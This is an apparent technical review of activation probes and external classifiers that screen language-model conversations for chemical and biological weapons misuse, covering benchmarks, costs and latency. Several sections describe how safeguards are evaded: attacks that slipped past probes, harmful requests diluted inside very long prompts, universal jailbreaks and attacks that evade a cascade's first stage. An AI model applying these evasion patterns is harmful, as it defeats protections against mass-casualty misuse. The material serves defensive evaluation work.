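The 2026 test by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues covers answers as well as prompts. It uses about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract CBRN information. None of these testers' work was in the training data. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details, and further filters removed refusals. The researchers set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

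At this setting, about 1.4% of the 7,000 attacks (roughly 100) got past a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as another three times that size, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Training probes with either smoothing or softmax weighting reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

The 1.4% figure may be too low because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even if the harmful details had already appeared. They also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

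All the classifiers refused the same share of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give no figure for the difference.

### Biology and chemistry tests on open models

He et al. published the most detailed static comparison in April 2026. They trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 2, three openly available models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each.

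For biology, they trained on attacks that scatter a harmful request across a longer text or disguise the answer. They tested on two datasets. One combines the 7,000 recorded attacks from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other, Bio-Conv, is an in-house collection of biology conversations, only some of which violate the usage policy.

The researchers generated training data about chemical weapons. A language model broke a written policy into individual rules, and the researchers combined each rule with an invented persona and a situation, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, a model without refusal training wrote one harmful request and one harmless question on a related subject. The test used 895 harmful examples from earlier red-teaming (paid or organized attempts to defeat safeguards) and seven sets of harmless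 texts.

The comparison included five other probes. Three pool scores over the complete exchange, using a plain average, a softmax-weighted average or learned attention weights, so they cannot run as streaming detectors in that form. The other two work on windows: the rolling-window attention probe from Google DeepMind and the probe from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, which the paper calls SWiM. In addition, He and colleagues fine-tuned language models as classifiers.

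Among the probes, the proposed one, with Top-K pooling and the variance penalty, did best in biology. On Llama 3.1, its log-space AUROC averaged 82.15% over the two biology sets, against 65.35% for SWiM. Top-K pooling alone reached 78.83%, so it accounts for most of the gain. The improvement was similar on the other models, from 60.87% to 80.47% on Qwen3 and from 70.53% to 84.62% on Gemma 2. The fine-tuned Llama classifier scored 82.40%, about the same as the probe's 82.15%.

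He and colleagues also report that the TPR at a 1% FPR rose by 35.55% "relative to strong streaming baselines". This could be a proportional increase or a difference in percentage points. If the older probe had caught 50% of the harmful exchanges, the new one would catch about 68% on the first reading and about 86% on the second. The second is more likely, since the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC reported alongside it is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%. Either way, the older probe must have missed more than a quarter of the harmful exchanges at this setting.

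The gains in chemistry were smaller. Averaged over the seven harmless sets, Top-K with the penalty scored 81.68% on Llama 3.1, 76.22% on Qwen3 and 78.14% on Gemma 2, which is 2.8, 2.8 and 1.7 points above SWiM. The paper's summary gives gains of 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points, but these do not match its scores for the individual sets. On Llama 3.1, the gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. The fine-tuned classifier did worse here, scoring at least ten points below the probe.

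Probes performed better when the models they guarded were larger. In the chemistry tests on Qwen3, the score rose from 76.22% with 8 billion parameters to 78.99% with 14 billion and 80.48% with 32 billion. SWiM improved by a similar amount. This is encouraging for commercial models, which are generally larger still, but three sizes of one model family are not enough to establish a trend.

The advantage did not extend to every kind of risk. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on six datasets of high-stakes conversations, such as medical and mental-health exchanges, used in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). On these datasets, the Top-K probe on Llama 3.1 scored 66.50%, against 74.00% for the fine-tuned classifier, and some of the simpler probes also outperformed it. They offer two explanations. The exchanges average about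 300 tokens, a tenth of the length of the CBRN exchanges, so there is less sustained evidence to collect. The definition of "high-stakes" is also looser than the expert-informed rules for chemistry and biology.

On Llama 3.1, a probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.88% on English exchanges and 99.66% on those in other languages. Training on all languages raised the second figure only to 99.74%. This suggests that the probe detects something more general than English vocabulary. However, the test used the WildChat-based set and ordinary AUROC, and every score was above 99.6%, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem at low false positive rates.

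### Why ordinary chat is an easy test

The biology averages combine two test sets with very different results. On Llama 3.1, the Top-K probe has a log-space AUROC of 96.00% when the harmless texts are ordinary chat, but 68.29% when they are biology conversations. Across the low range of false positive rates, the probe misses an average of about 4% of harmful exchanges in the first case and about 32% in the second.

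The table compares it with the rolling-window attention probe. Most of the scores come directly from the paper, but that probe's scores in the last column for Qwen3 and Gemma 2 are calculated from the paper's published averages.

| Guarded model | Probe | Recorded attacks and ordinary chat | Biology conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Top-K with penalty | 96.00% | 68.29% |
| Llama 3.1 | Rolling-window attention | 93.41% | 19.58% |
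| Qwen3 | Top-K with penalty | 94.07% | 66.88% |
| Qwen3 | Rolling-window attention | 93.19% | 17.27% |
| Gemma 2 | Top-K with penalty | 95.24% | 73.99% |
| Gemma 2 | Rolling-window attention | 97.22% | 49.18% |

On Gemma 2, the rolling-window probe leads the other probe by 2 points when tested against ordinary chat but trails it by 25 points on biology conversations. A developer who tested only against ordinary chat would therefore have chosen the rolling-window probe. On Qwen3, the two probes score almost the same against ordinary chat but differ by about 50 points on the biology conversations.

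Ordinary chat provides easy negatives, which are harmless examples so unlike the attacks that a detector can classify them correctly without identifying what makes an attack harmful. Suppose a detector flags every text about dangerous pathogens. If one in a thousand ordinary conversations touches on that subject, the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches nearly every biological attack, which is an excellent result. On a set made up entirely of conversations about pathogens, it flags everything, so it can't separate attacks from harmless conversations.

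Bio-Conv also has its own harmful examples, which may be harder to detect than the recorded attacks, so the harmless texts may not account for the whole drop. The chemistry tests separate the two effects better, because they set the same 895 harmful examples against each harmless set in turn. These are the scores of the Top-K probe on Llama 3.1:

| Harmless set | Contents | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
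| MMLU | School and college science exam questions | 99.87% |
| ChemPile | Entries from across the fields of chemistry | 94.45% |
| WildChat, random | Users' conversations outside chemistry | 87.63% |
| GPQA | Very difficult science questions | 81.19% |
| Ether0 | Chemistry reasoning tasks | 78.30% |
| WildChat, chemistry | Users' own chemistry questions | 68.00% |
| SmolInstruct | Requests to generate molecules | 62.33% |

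The score ranges from 62% to nearly 100%, even though the harmful examples are the same in every row. Subject matter explains only part of this range. The exam questions cover chemistry and biology, yet the probe separates them from attacks more easily than it does random chat, perhaps because exam questions have a distinctive form. Users' chemistry questions resemble attacks in both subject and form, and a deployed probe would have to let them through. The 68.00% is therefore a better guide to practical use than the 99.87%.

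The low end of these scores depends on very few texts. There are 895 chemistry questions from WildChat, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to less than one false alarm. SmolInstruct has only 50 examples, so a single false alarm is an FPR of 2%, and a few unusual texts could change its score considerably.

Some overlap between harmless and harmful science is probably unavoidable. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which studies how to train models to refuse dangerous questions selectively, plotted virology exam questions and hazardous biology questions along their main directions of variation. About 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that holds 90% of the hazardous ones. This figure does not translate directly into a false positive rate, because a linear probe draws a single boundary through its own, much larger space of activations, but it illustrates why adjusting the threshold alone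 will not separate the two groups cleanly.

The same reasoning applies to the 1.4% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported. They set the threshold on WildChat, where most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or science. Limiting the probe to refusing 0.1% of harmless biology conversations would have required a higher threshold, which would have let more attacks through.

### Which layers and activations to use

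The choice of activations can matter more than the choice of training objective. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. Much earlier work on probes used the residual stream. He and colleagues trained probes on each of the three and found that the residual stream was never the best:

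| Guarded model | Best in biology | Gain over residual stream | Best in chemistry | Gain over residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Attention | 1.5 points | MLP | 12 points |
| Qwen3 | MLP | 3.6 points | MLP | 6.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | Attention | 2.4 points | MLP | 10.9 points |

In chemistry, switching from the residual stream to MLP activations raised the log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points, several times the gain from switching from SWiM to Top-K pooling. Other kinds of probe also benefited. The biology results are less clear, since MLP activations beat attention activations by only 0.6 points on Qwen3. He et al. used attention activations for biology and MLP activations for chemistry in their main results, but do not explain why the subjects differ. A developer with a new model would have to repeat the comparison.

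The published comparisons of activation types, and of settings such as *K* and the amount of smoothing, use the test sets. Choosing the best option on the same data used for the final score makes that score somewhat optimistic. In chemistry, the choice of activations improves results too much for this bias to explain the whole gain, but the bias could account for some of the smaller differences.

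A second choice is how many layers to read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got their lowest attack success rate, 1.4%, with all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and every smaller selection did worse. Earlier work in 2025 had found that single-layer probes performed consistently well up to the final layer. These results are compatible because one layer can hold most of the useful information while others add details that it lacks or that a linear probe cannot read from it. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer halfway through the model for their rolling-window probe and did not test an all-layer version. The comparison by He and colleagues included one, because it gave every probe activations from all layers. In biology, the rolling-window probe still trailed the linear Top-K probe in five of the six results in the table above.

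### Alarming words in harmless requests

He and colleagues built a separate test for false alarms triggered by single words. They took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons from the written rules behind Constitutional Classifiers and combined each with 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and questions about word origins. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each combination. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated how suspicious each prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the 448 prompts rated 1, the score for prompts that no reasonable person would find suspicious.

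Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the main biology tests. Top-K pooling still beat SWiM, by 1.53 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 on Qwen3, and came second overall on both models. The fine-tuned classifier's score fell by a comparable amount, so the weakness is not limited to linear probes. A small general-purpose model had correctly classified all of these prompts as harmless, so the text contains enough information to do so. The more likely cause is the training data, where hazardous terms appear mostly in harmful or serious scientific exchanges and rarely in contexts such as crosswords.

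The test compares rankings without setting a threshold, so it does not measure how many of the 448 prompts a working system would block. To examine single cases, He and colleagues treated the smoothed score at each token of a harmless text as a possible threshold and calculated the share of harmful exchanges that would never reach it. If that share is 30% for a token, for example, a probe could let the token pass only by missing 30% of the harmful exchanges.

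By this measure, the Top-K probe correctly let through the "Neo-Ebola" request and a similar one, both of which SWiM had flagged. The paper shows four more conversations, full of ordinary biological terms, in which the older probes raised false alarms and the new one did not. These selected examples illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it helps.

Most of the probes, including the new one, failed on conversations about the disease video game *Plague Inc.* Players' requests use the same vocabulary as harmful ones and appear to have the same purpose. Only the fictional setting makes them harmless, and a player may mention it once or just imply it. The training objective cannot make a probe learn this distinction if the model's activations represent the game only weakly, or if the training data contain too few such conversations.

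*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse failures in probes for harmful requests in general. The researchers trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one of everyday instructions, using the last layer at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new examples from the same sets. But a probe for Llama 3.1 recognized only 29% and 42% of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful sets, and these figures fell to 7.5% and 15% when the probe was trained on a different harmful set.

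Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified most of these harmless questions as harmful, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% after the researchers rephrased the questions. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with violent words, such as a request to "kill" a computer process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, which again suggests that those tests required little understanding.

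These results show the effect of training on harmless examples that are easy to tell from harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' harmful requests differed from the everyday instructions in form as well as content, so a probe could learn to separate them by form alone. The chemistry and biology probes should be less prone to this because their training data included harmless science, often written in parallel with the harmful examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes trained on varied synthetic data worked well on real conversations from other sources. But unfamiliar data remain a more general problem. David and Fomin cite earlier work in which the AUROC of classifiers for malicious prompts fell by 8 to 16 points on datasets left out of training.

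### Attacks inside very long prompts

A probe that recognizes a harmful request in a short prompt can also miss the same request in a much longer one. The clearest evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who studied prompts about cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on about 3,200 short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large blocks of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

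The table gives error rates for several probes and for Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The last column covers harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
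| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 14.75% |

Dilution by harmless tokens explains the first row. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt and every other token scores −4, the harmful tokens would need an average score of about 36,000 to lift the overall average above zero. Even if attention weights count each harmful token about 150 times as much as a harmless one, the request still gets less than 2% of the total weight. A ten-token window avoids this dilution by comparing each token only with its neighbors.

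The moving average has the opposite weakness. It made the linear probe effective in the 2025 bioweapons test, and it finds nearly all the long attacks here too. But it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, because a long text gives it many chances to cross the threshold. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 231 long attacks and only 61 harmless security conversations, so small differences between rows may be chance, but the difference between 75% and 11% is too large to be.

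Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further work because it kept both kinds of error fairly low on long prompts, though it missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns. The attention probe did slightly better on all three measures in the table when its training included long prompts, but this training took 22 times as much compute. On ordinary classification tasks, where the training and test texts came from the same sources, the plain attention probe ranked at the top, with a median AUROC of 98.3% against 97.9% for the rolling-window version. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but a test without very long prompts could easily have favored it.

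External classifiers can also miss a short harmful passage in a long text, as the result for Flash-Lite shows. *LongGuard* (2026) examined the internals of six language models used as safety classifiers. As harmless filler lengthened the text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of attention on the harmful passage at the point of decision fell by a factor of 3 to 5.

Nobody has published a comparable test for chemical or biological misuse. The dilution depends on the length of the text, not its subject, so whole-text averaging should fail here too. The error rates of the better designs may differ, since harmless code and harmless biology could trigger different false alarms. The available recordings average about 3,000 tokens in one study and are limited to 20,000 in the other, so they do not settle the question.

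### What recordings leave out

The people who wrote the recorded attacks were trying to defeat other safeguards. In the 2025 study, they had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which ran on an older model. Such attacks can reveal a weakness in a probe only by accident. They may also bias comparisons with external classifiers in the probes' favor, because an attacker who spent days looking for one external classifier's blind spots may have found some that other external classifiers share. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their probes against attackers who were targeting them, as do He and colleagues.

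An average over recorded attacks also doesn't show whether the successful ones share a strategy. This matters because the most serious threat is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question. Suppose that 1.4% of attacks succeed. If the successes are scattered at random, the chance that one strategy gets past the probe on five given questions is less than one in a billion. If they all come from a single strategy, the average is still 1.4%, but that strategy may work nearly every time, and an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

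TPR also doesn't measure how early a probe flags an exchange. A flag anywhere in the exchange counts as a success, so two probes with the same TPR could let through very different amounts of dangerous detail.

A fixed test becomes less informative the more often developers use it, because each time they keep the best-scoring version of the probe, they adapt it slightly to those particular attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn of this overfitting based on their experience with synthetic tests, and they recommend regular attacks by people as well as automated ones.

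## Measurements of computing cost and delay

Measurements of a streaming safeguard cover three quantities: extra computation, which adds to the developer's costs; waiting time, which slows the text that the user sees; and detection delay, which is the number of tokens that appear between the start of the harmful text and when the system stops the answer. A safeguard can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an external classifier on its own hardware may be expensive without slowing the user, while a probe that adds almost no computation may let a paragraph of harmful text through before it reacts.

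### The cost of one probe

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use this to estimate the cost of an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They take the model to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

They compare the probe with a small external classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. A language model uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so 4 billion parameters need about 8 billion operations per token. On these figures, the classifier needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

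The dimensions are wrong for this model. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, gives its architecture as 62 layers with 5,376 activations each. The figure of 46 layers fits the older Gemma 2 27B, but that model has 4,608 activations per layer, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). The corrected estimate is

$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 \approx 667{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

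and the ratio falls to about 12,000. (The model therefore has about 333,000 activations per token, where the paper's example has 188,000.) The 8 billion operations hold up, since Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model about 3.9 billion parameters, leaving out the part that processes images.

The correction nearly doubles the probe's computation, but the probe still adds only roughly 0.001% to the approximately 54 billion operations per token that Gemma 3 27B itself needs. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model used as a classifier.

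### Savings from cascades

A probe this cheap can check all traffic and leave only the suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of such a cascade as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful exchanges because these make up a negligible part of real traffic.

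The actual computing costs are confidential, so the percentages here are illustrative. The moving-average probe is assumed to cost 0.1% as much as the guarded model, the suffix probe 3%, and the second stage, a classifier as large as the guarded model, 100%. If the first stage passes on 5% of exchanges, the cascade costs 5.1% with the moving-average probe and 8% with the suffix probe. The two probes detect attacks about equally well, so the moving-average probe is the better first stage. In the 2025 tests, the best cascades had less than a tenth of the large classifier's computing cost, with no significant loss of accuracy.

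Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the computing costs of four complete safeguards in 2026:

| Safeguard | Design | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One larger classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% to a larger one | 27.8 |
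| Production system | A linear probe checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier | 3.5 |

These costs are percentages of the last-generation safeguard's cost, not of the guarded model's. The original version of that safeguard added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. If the version in the comparison cost about the same, the production system adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. This agrees with the figure of about 1% that Anthropic gives for the new system. (Paid testers also found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the production system than in the other three.)

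The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also replaced the main classifier with a newer, better optimized one, which alone reduced computation threefold.

Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, the small classifier. It uses about a third as much computation per exchange as the larger classifier. Running the small classifier on all traffic and the larger one on a tenth of traffic takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the larger one on everything, and the first stage makes up 77% of that total. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's computation.

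The published figures are consistent with each other. If 27.8 is 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic, the full amount is about 64. The production system's probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the figure in the table. The second stage therefore accounts for almost all of the production system's compute, which rises and falls with the escalation rate.

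### Combining the two scores

The production system also uses the probe's score in the final decision. For an escalated exchange, it computes

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of +3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined logit is +1.2, and a system with a threshold of zero stops an answer that the classifier alone would have let through. If the probe gives a weak false alarm of +1 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is −1.25 and the answer continues.

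Averaging two classifiers' scores in this way (ensembling) helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe and the larger external classifier ranked the roughly 7,000 recorded attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did. Every text in the set is an attack, so a low score is always a mistake, and the weaker agreement means that the probe and the larger external classifier tend to miss different attacks. All three were trained on data from the same sources, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the guarded model's activations while the external classifiers process the text themselves.

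On the same attacks, the probe and the larger external classifier together missed far fewer than either did alone. Adding the small external classifier to the larger one helped only modestly and took much more computation. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which makes the results somewhat optimistic, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

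Another cascade averages the probe's and the larger classifier's scores for each escalated exchange and uses the probe's score alone for the rest. In tests, it stopped more attacks than the larger classifier did alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. To use so little, it can have sent at most about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. The production system escalates several times that share.

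In Kramár and colleagues' cascade for prompts about cyberattacks, the probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, handles the cases in between. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks.

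The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking them. Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%, which left little room for a clear improvement. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave no better results than Flash at any cost level.

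### Attacks that the first stage misses

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues object that, in their own cascades, the strong second-stage classifier never runs on an attack that the first stage scores as harmless, so no improvement to the second stage would stop such an attack.

In the 2025 tests, some cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, even without averaging the scores. The researchers think this happened because the first stage screened out many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged. They warn that the advantage may disappear if attackers can find prompts that reliably get past the first stage.

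Differences between the probe's and the classifier's mistakes can therefore hurt as well as help. If each catches 95% of attacks and they miss the same ones, a cascade that flags an exchange only when both flag it still catches 95%. If their mistakes are independent, the cascade catches only about 90%, because it loses the attacks that either one misses. Averaging the scores can recover some of the classifier's misses but not the probe's, because the system doesn't compute an average for exchanges the probe lets through.

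A lower threshold for the probe reduces this risk. For the two-stage cascade without a probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The extra compute would be modest in the production system too, since by the calculation above, doubling its escalation rate would raise the compute it uses from about 0.8% to about 1.7% of the guarded model's. But a lower threshold would not help catch an attack that the probe scores like an ordinary conversation.

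### Waiting time for the user

The amount of computation a detector adds is a poor guide to the delay it causes. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) reports both for ToRA, a detector that works inside the guarded model but does more than a probe. ToRA runs a second, slightly modified pass through the upper half of the model's layers and uses the result to judge the text. This adds a calculated 41% to the model's arithmetic, but it increased the measured time per token by only 2.8% to 4.0%.

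A model serving a single user spends most of its time reading its weights from memory, while much of the processor's arithmetic capacity is idle. ToRA uses this idle capacity and reads each shared weight once for both passes. The researchers compared ToRA with two other detectors on the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B. SingProbe increased the time per token by 1.2% to 1.7%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model with its own weights, increased it by 84% to 89% and needed about 2 GiB of extra memory for long texts, compared with about 6 MiB for SingProbe.

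This comparison favors ToRA. The separate guard was as large as the model it guarded, but a developer would normally choose a smaller one. Commercial services also often process many users' requests together, which leaves less computing capacity idle. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that ToRA's advantage may then shrink. A linear probe depends less on idle capacity because it does little arithmetic.

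An external classifier adds little delay if it checks each chunk of an answer while the model writes the next. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks chunks of about ten tokens and takes 36 milliseconds per check. An average answer in the test has 16 chunks, so pausing the model for every check adds 576 milliseconds in total. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the user waits only an extra 36 milliseconds for the final check, as long as a check takes less time than writing a chunk. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes ten tokens in about 31 milliseconds, so the checks fall slightly behind and the total added wait rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

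Some safeguards also delay the first token. The one in *ADTGuard* (2026) makes its first risk decision before the answer begins, which added 22 to 25 milliseconds whether the prompt had 128 tokens or 2,048, a delay few users would notice. It also increased the total time by about 12%, so a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3.

Developers sometimes report a guard's compute use in units that look like waiting time. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports 0.37 milliseconds per token for a streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters. The guard monitors 64 answers at once and scores one token from each in a 23.7-millisecond step, so the reported figure is 23.7 divided by 64. This figure is right for estimating hardware costs, but each answer waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces one every 10 milliseconds,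 so it would have to slow down, or the guard would have to score several tokens per step. The developers attribute most of the step time to software overhead and expect a known optimization to reduce it substantially.

A probe avoids most of these scheduling problems. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that it can produce its score while the guarded model selects the next token, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one pass of its own. In a cascade, only escalated exchanges wait for the second stage. During that wait, the system must either pause the answer or let more tokens through, so a shorter wait for the user can mean a longer detection delay.

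### How much harmful text appears before the stop

Zibakhsh and colleagues measured detection delay on 813 unsafe responses from a public test set that marks the first unsafe sentence in each. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% or 1% of a separate collection of safe responses. The delay is the median number of tokens from the start of the unsafe text to the flag.

| Detector | Caught at 5% false alarms | Median delay | Caught at 1% false alarms | Median delay |
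|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (separate guard) | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe (probe) | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA (adapted layers) | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

ToRA caught nearly as many unsafe responses as the separate guard and reacted sooner, with a delay of 8.3 tokens averaged over three training runs. SingProbe was about as fast as the guard at the looser setting and faster at the stricter one, but it missed many more unsafe responses. The thresholds may explain part of this gap. On another set of safe responses, SingProbe flagged 4.8% at the looser setting and ToRA flagged 8.3%, so SingProbe was in effect held to a tighter limit on false alarms.

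A delay of five or seven tokens is only a few words, which matters little if the harmful part of an answer runs to several paragraphs. Misses matter far more, because a missed response runs to the end. The median of 12 tokens can only be calculated from the responses that SingProbe caught, and at the 1% setting it caught fewer than half.

The results cover general harms, not weapons, and the researchers used a very small model and replayed existing responses instead of generating new ones. Stricter thresholds lengthened the delay for all three detectors. Even the 1% setting is ten times the refusal rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allowed when they tested their probe on weapons-related attacks. The 5% setting is closer to how a first stage works, since the production probe escalates a similar share of traffic.

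The delay depends heavily on the training labels. In a pilot run, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA without labels marking where the harm begins. This version caught 85.0% of the unsafe responses at the 5% setting, slightly more than the final version, but its median delay was 25 tokens, compared with 5 for the final version. The probes for chemical and biological misuse also learn from labels for whole exchanges. Their training objectives may make up for the less detailed labels, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not measure delay in their tests.

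The choice of test set can also make a detector look quicker than it is. The *SingProbe Technical Report* found that most unsafe responses in existing test sets turn harmful close to the start. On such a set, a detector that reacts to the first few words of every suspicious answer will have a short delay even if it doesn't recognize where the harm begins. The report therefore introduces SingStreamBench, which includes responses with long safe openings. It marks where harm begins in each response by judging each sentence together with the text before it.

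In Zibakhsh and colleagues' comparison, SingProbe had the highest AUROC on this benchmark, at 98.6%, compared with 94.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8% for ToRA. SingProbe may have had an advantage because the same language model annotated both the benchmark and the probe's training data.

### Stopping a safe answer too early

Lenin and colleagues identify two errors that arise only in streaming, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A guard can stop an answer that starts suspiciously but would have remained safe, or it can stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen the harmful part.

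The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 often made the first error because it had learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. In a test on matched pairs, in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned this because all but 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could usually get the right result without using the answer.

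When the developers relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe, the false positive rate halved, but the true positive rate fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then created 106,043 new responses, pairing every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe answers opened with safe text. They trained a copy of the guard on this set and averaged its weights with the original's. False positives on six general safety benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912, and overall accuracy improved.

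A probe that classifies whole exchanges could learn the same shortcut, since dangerous questions and dangerous answers usually occur together in its training data. It would then stop a safe, educational answer just because the question sounded alarming. Testing the probe on matched answers to the same prompt would directly check for this in chemistry and biology.

The researchers who developed *NExT-Guard* found signs of premature stopping in other guards. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, and two streaming guards trained on token labels, one of them a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to step in before the first marked token. This does no harm when the answer really does turn dangerous. But a guard that reacts before any harm has appeared must be responding to something else, such as a keyword or the prompt, and the same cue may occur in a harmless answer. (The comparison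 comes from the developers of a competing detector, which did better.)

Some scoring rules do not penalize this error. *Predict, Don't React* counts an alarm on the same 813 responses as on time if it comes at or before the end of the unsafe passage, so a guard that flagged the first token of every response would get a perfect score. Zibakhsh and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires the first flag to fall inside the unsafe passage. At the 5% setting, this lowers ToRA's result from 83.6% to 75.6% and SingProbe's from 71.8% to 61.5%.

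The right balance between the two errors depends on how long harmful answers usually are. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer if one token's probability of harm is at least 97.5%, or if two tokens in a row reach 70%. Lenin and colleagues rejected rules that require a longer run of high scores because such rules cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. The probes for chemical and biological misuse average over many more tokens. This is reasonable because a few words give little of the detailed help that a weapon would require.

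## Tests with attackers who adapt

In an adaptive test, people or programs attack the detector itself. They find out which attempts fail, change them and try again. Tests on recorded attacks leave out this trial and error, which a determined person would use after a first refusal.

The search matters because a detector can have a blind spot that a sample of attacks may miss. Suppose that one in every thousand possible attacks gets past a detector. A static test with 500 attacks has a 61% chance of including none of them, in which case the detector gets a perfect score. An attacker who tries 5,000 variations has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need far fewer attempts.

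An adaptive test also covers the software around the detector. While developing and testing their system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks. Running a classifier on stored text would not reveal such a bug.

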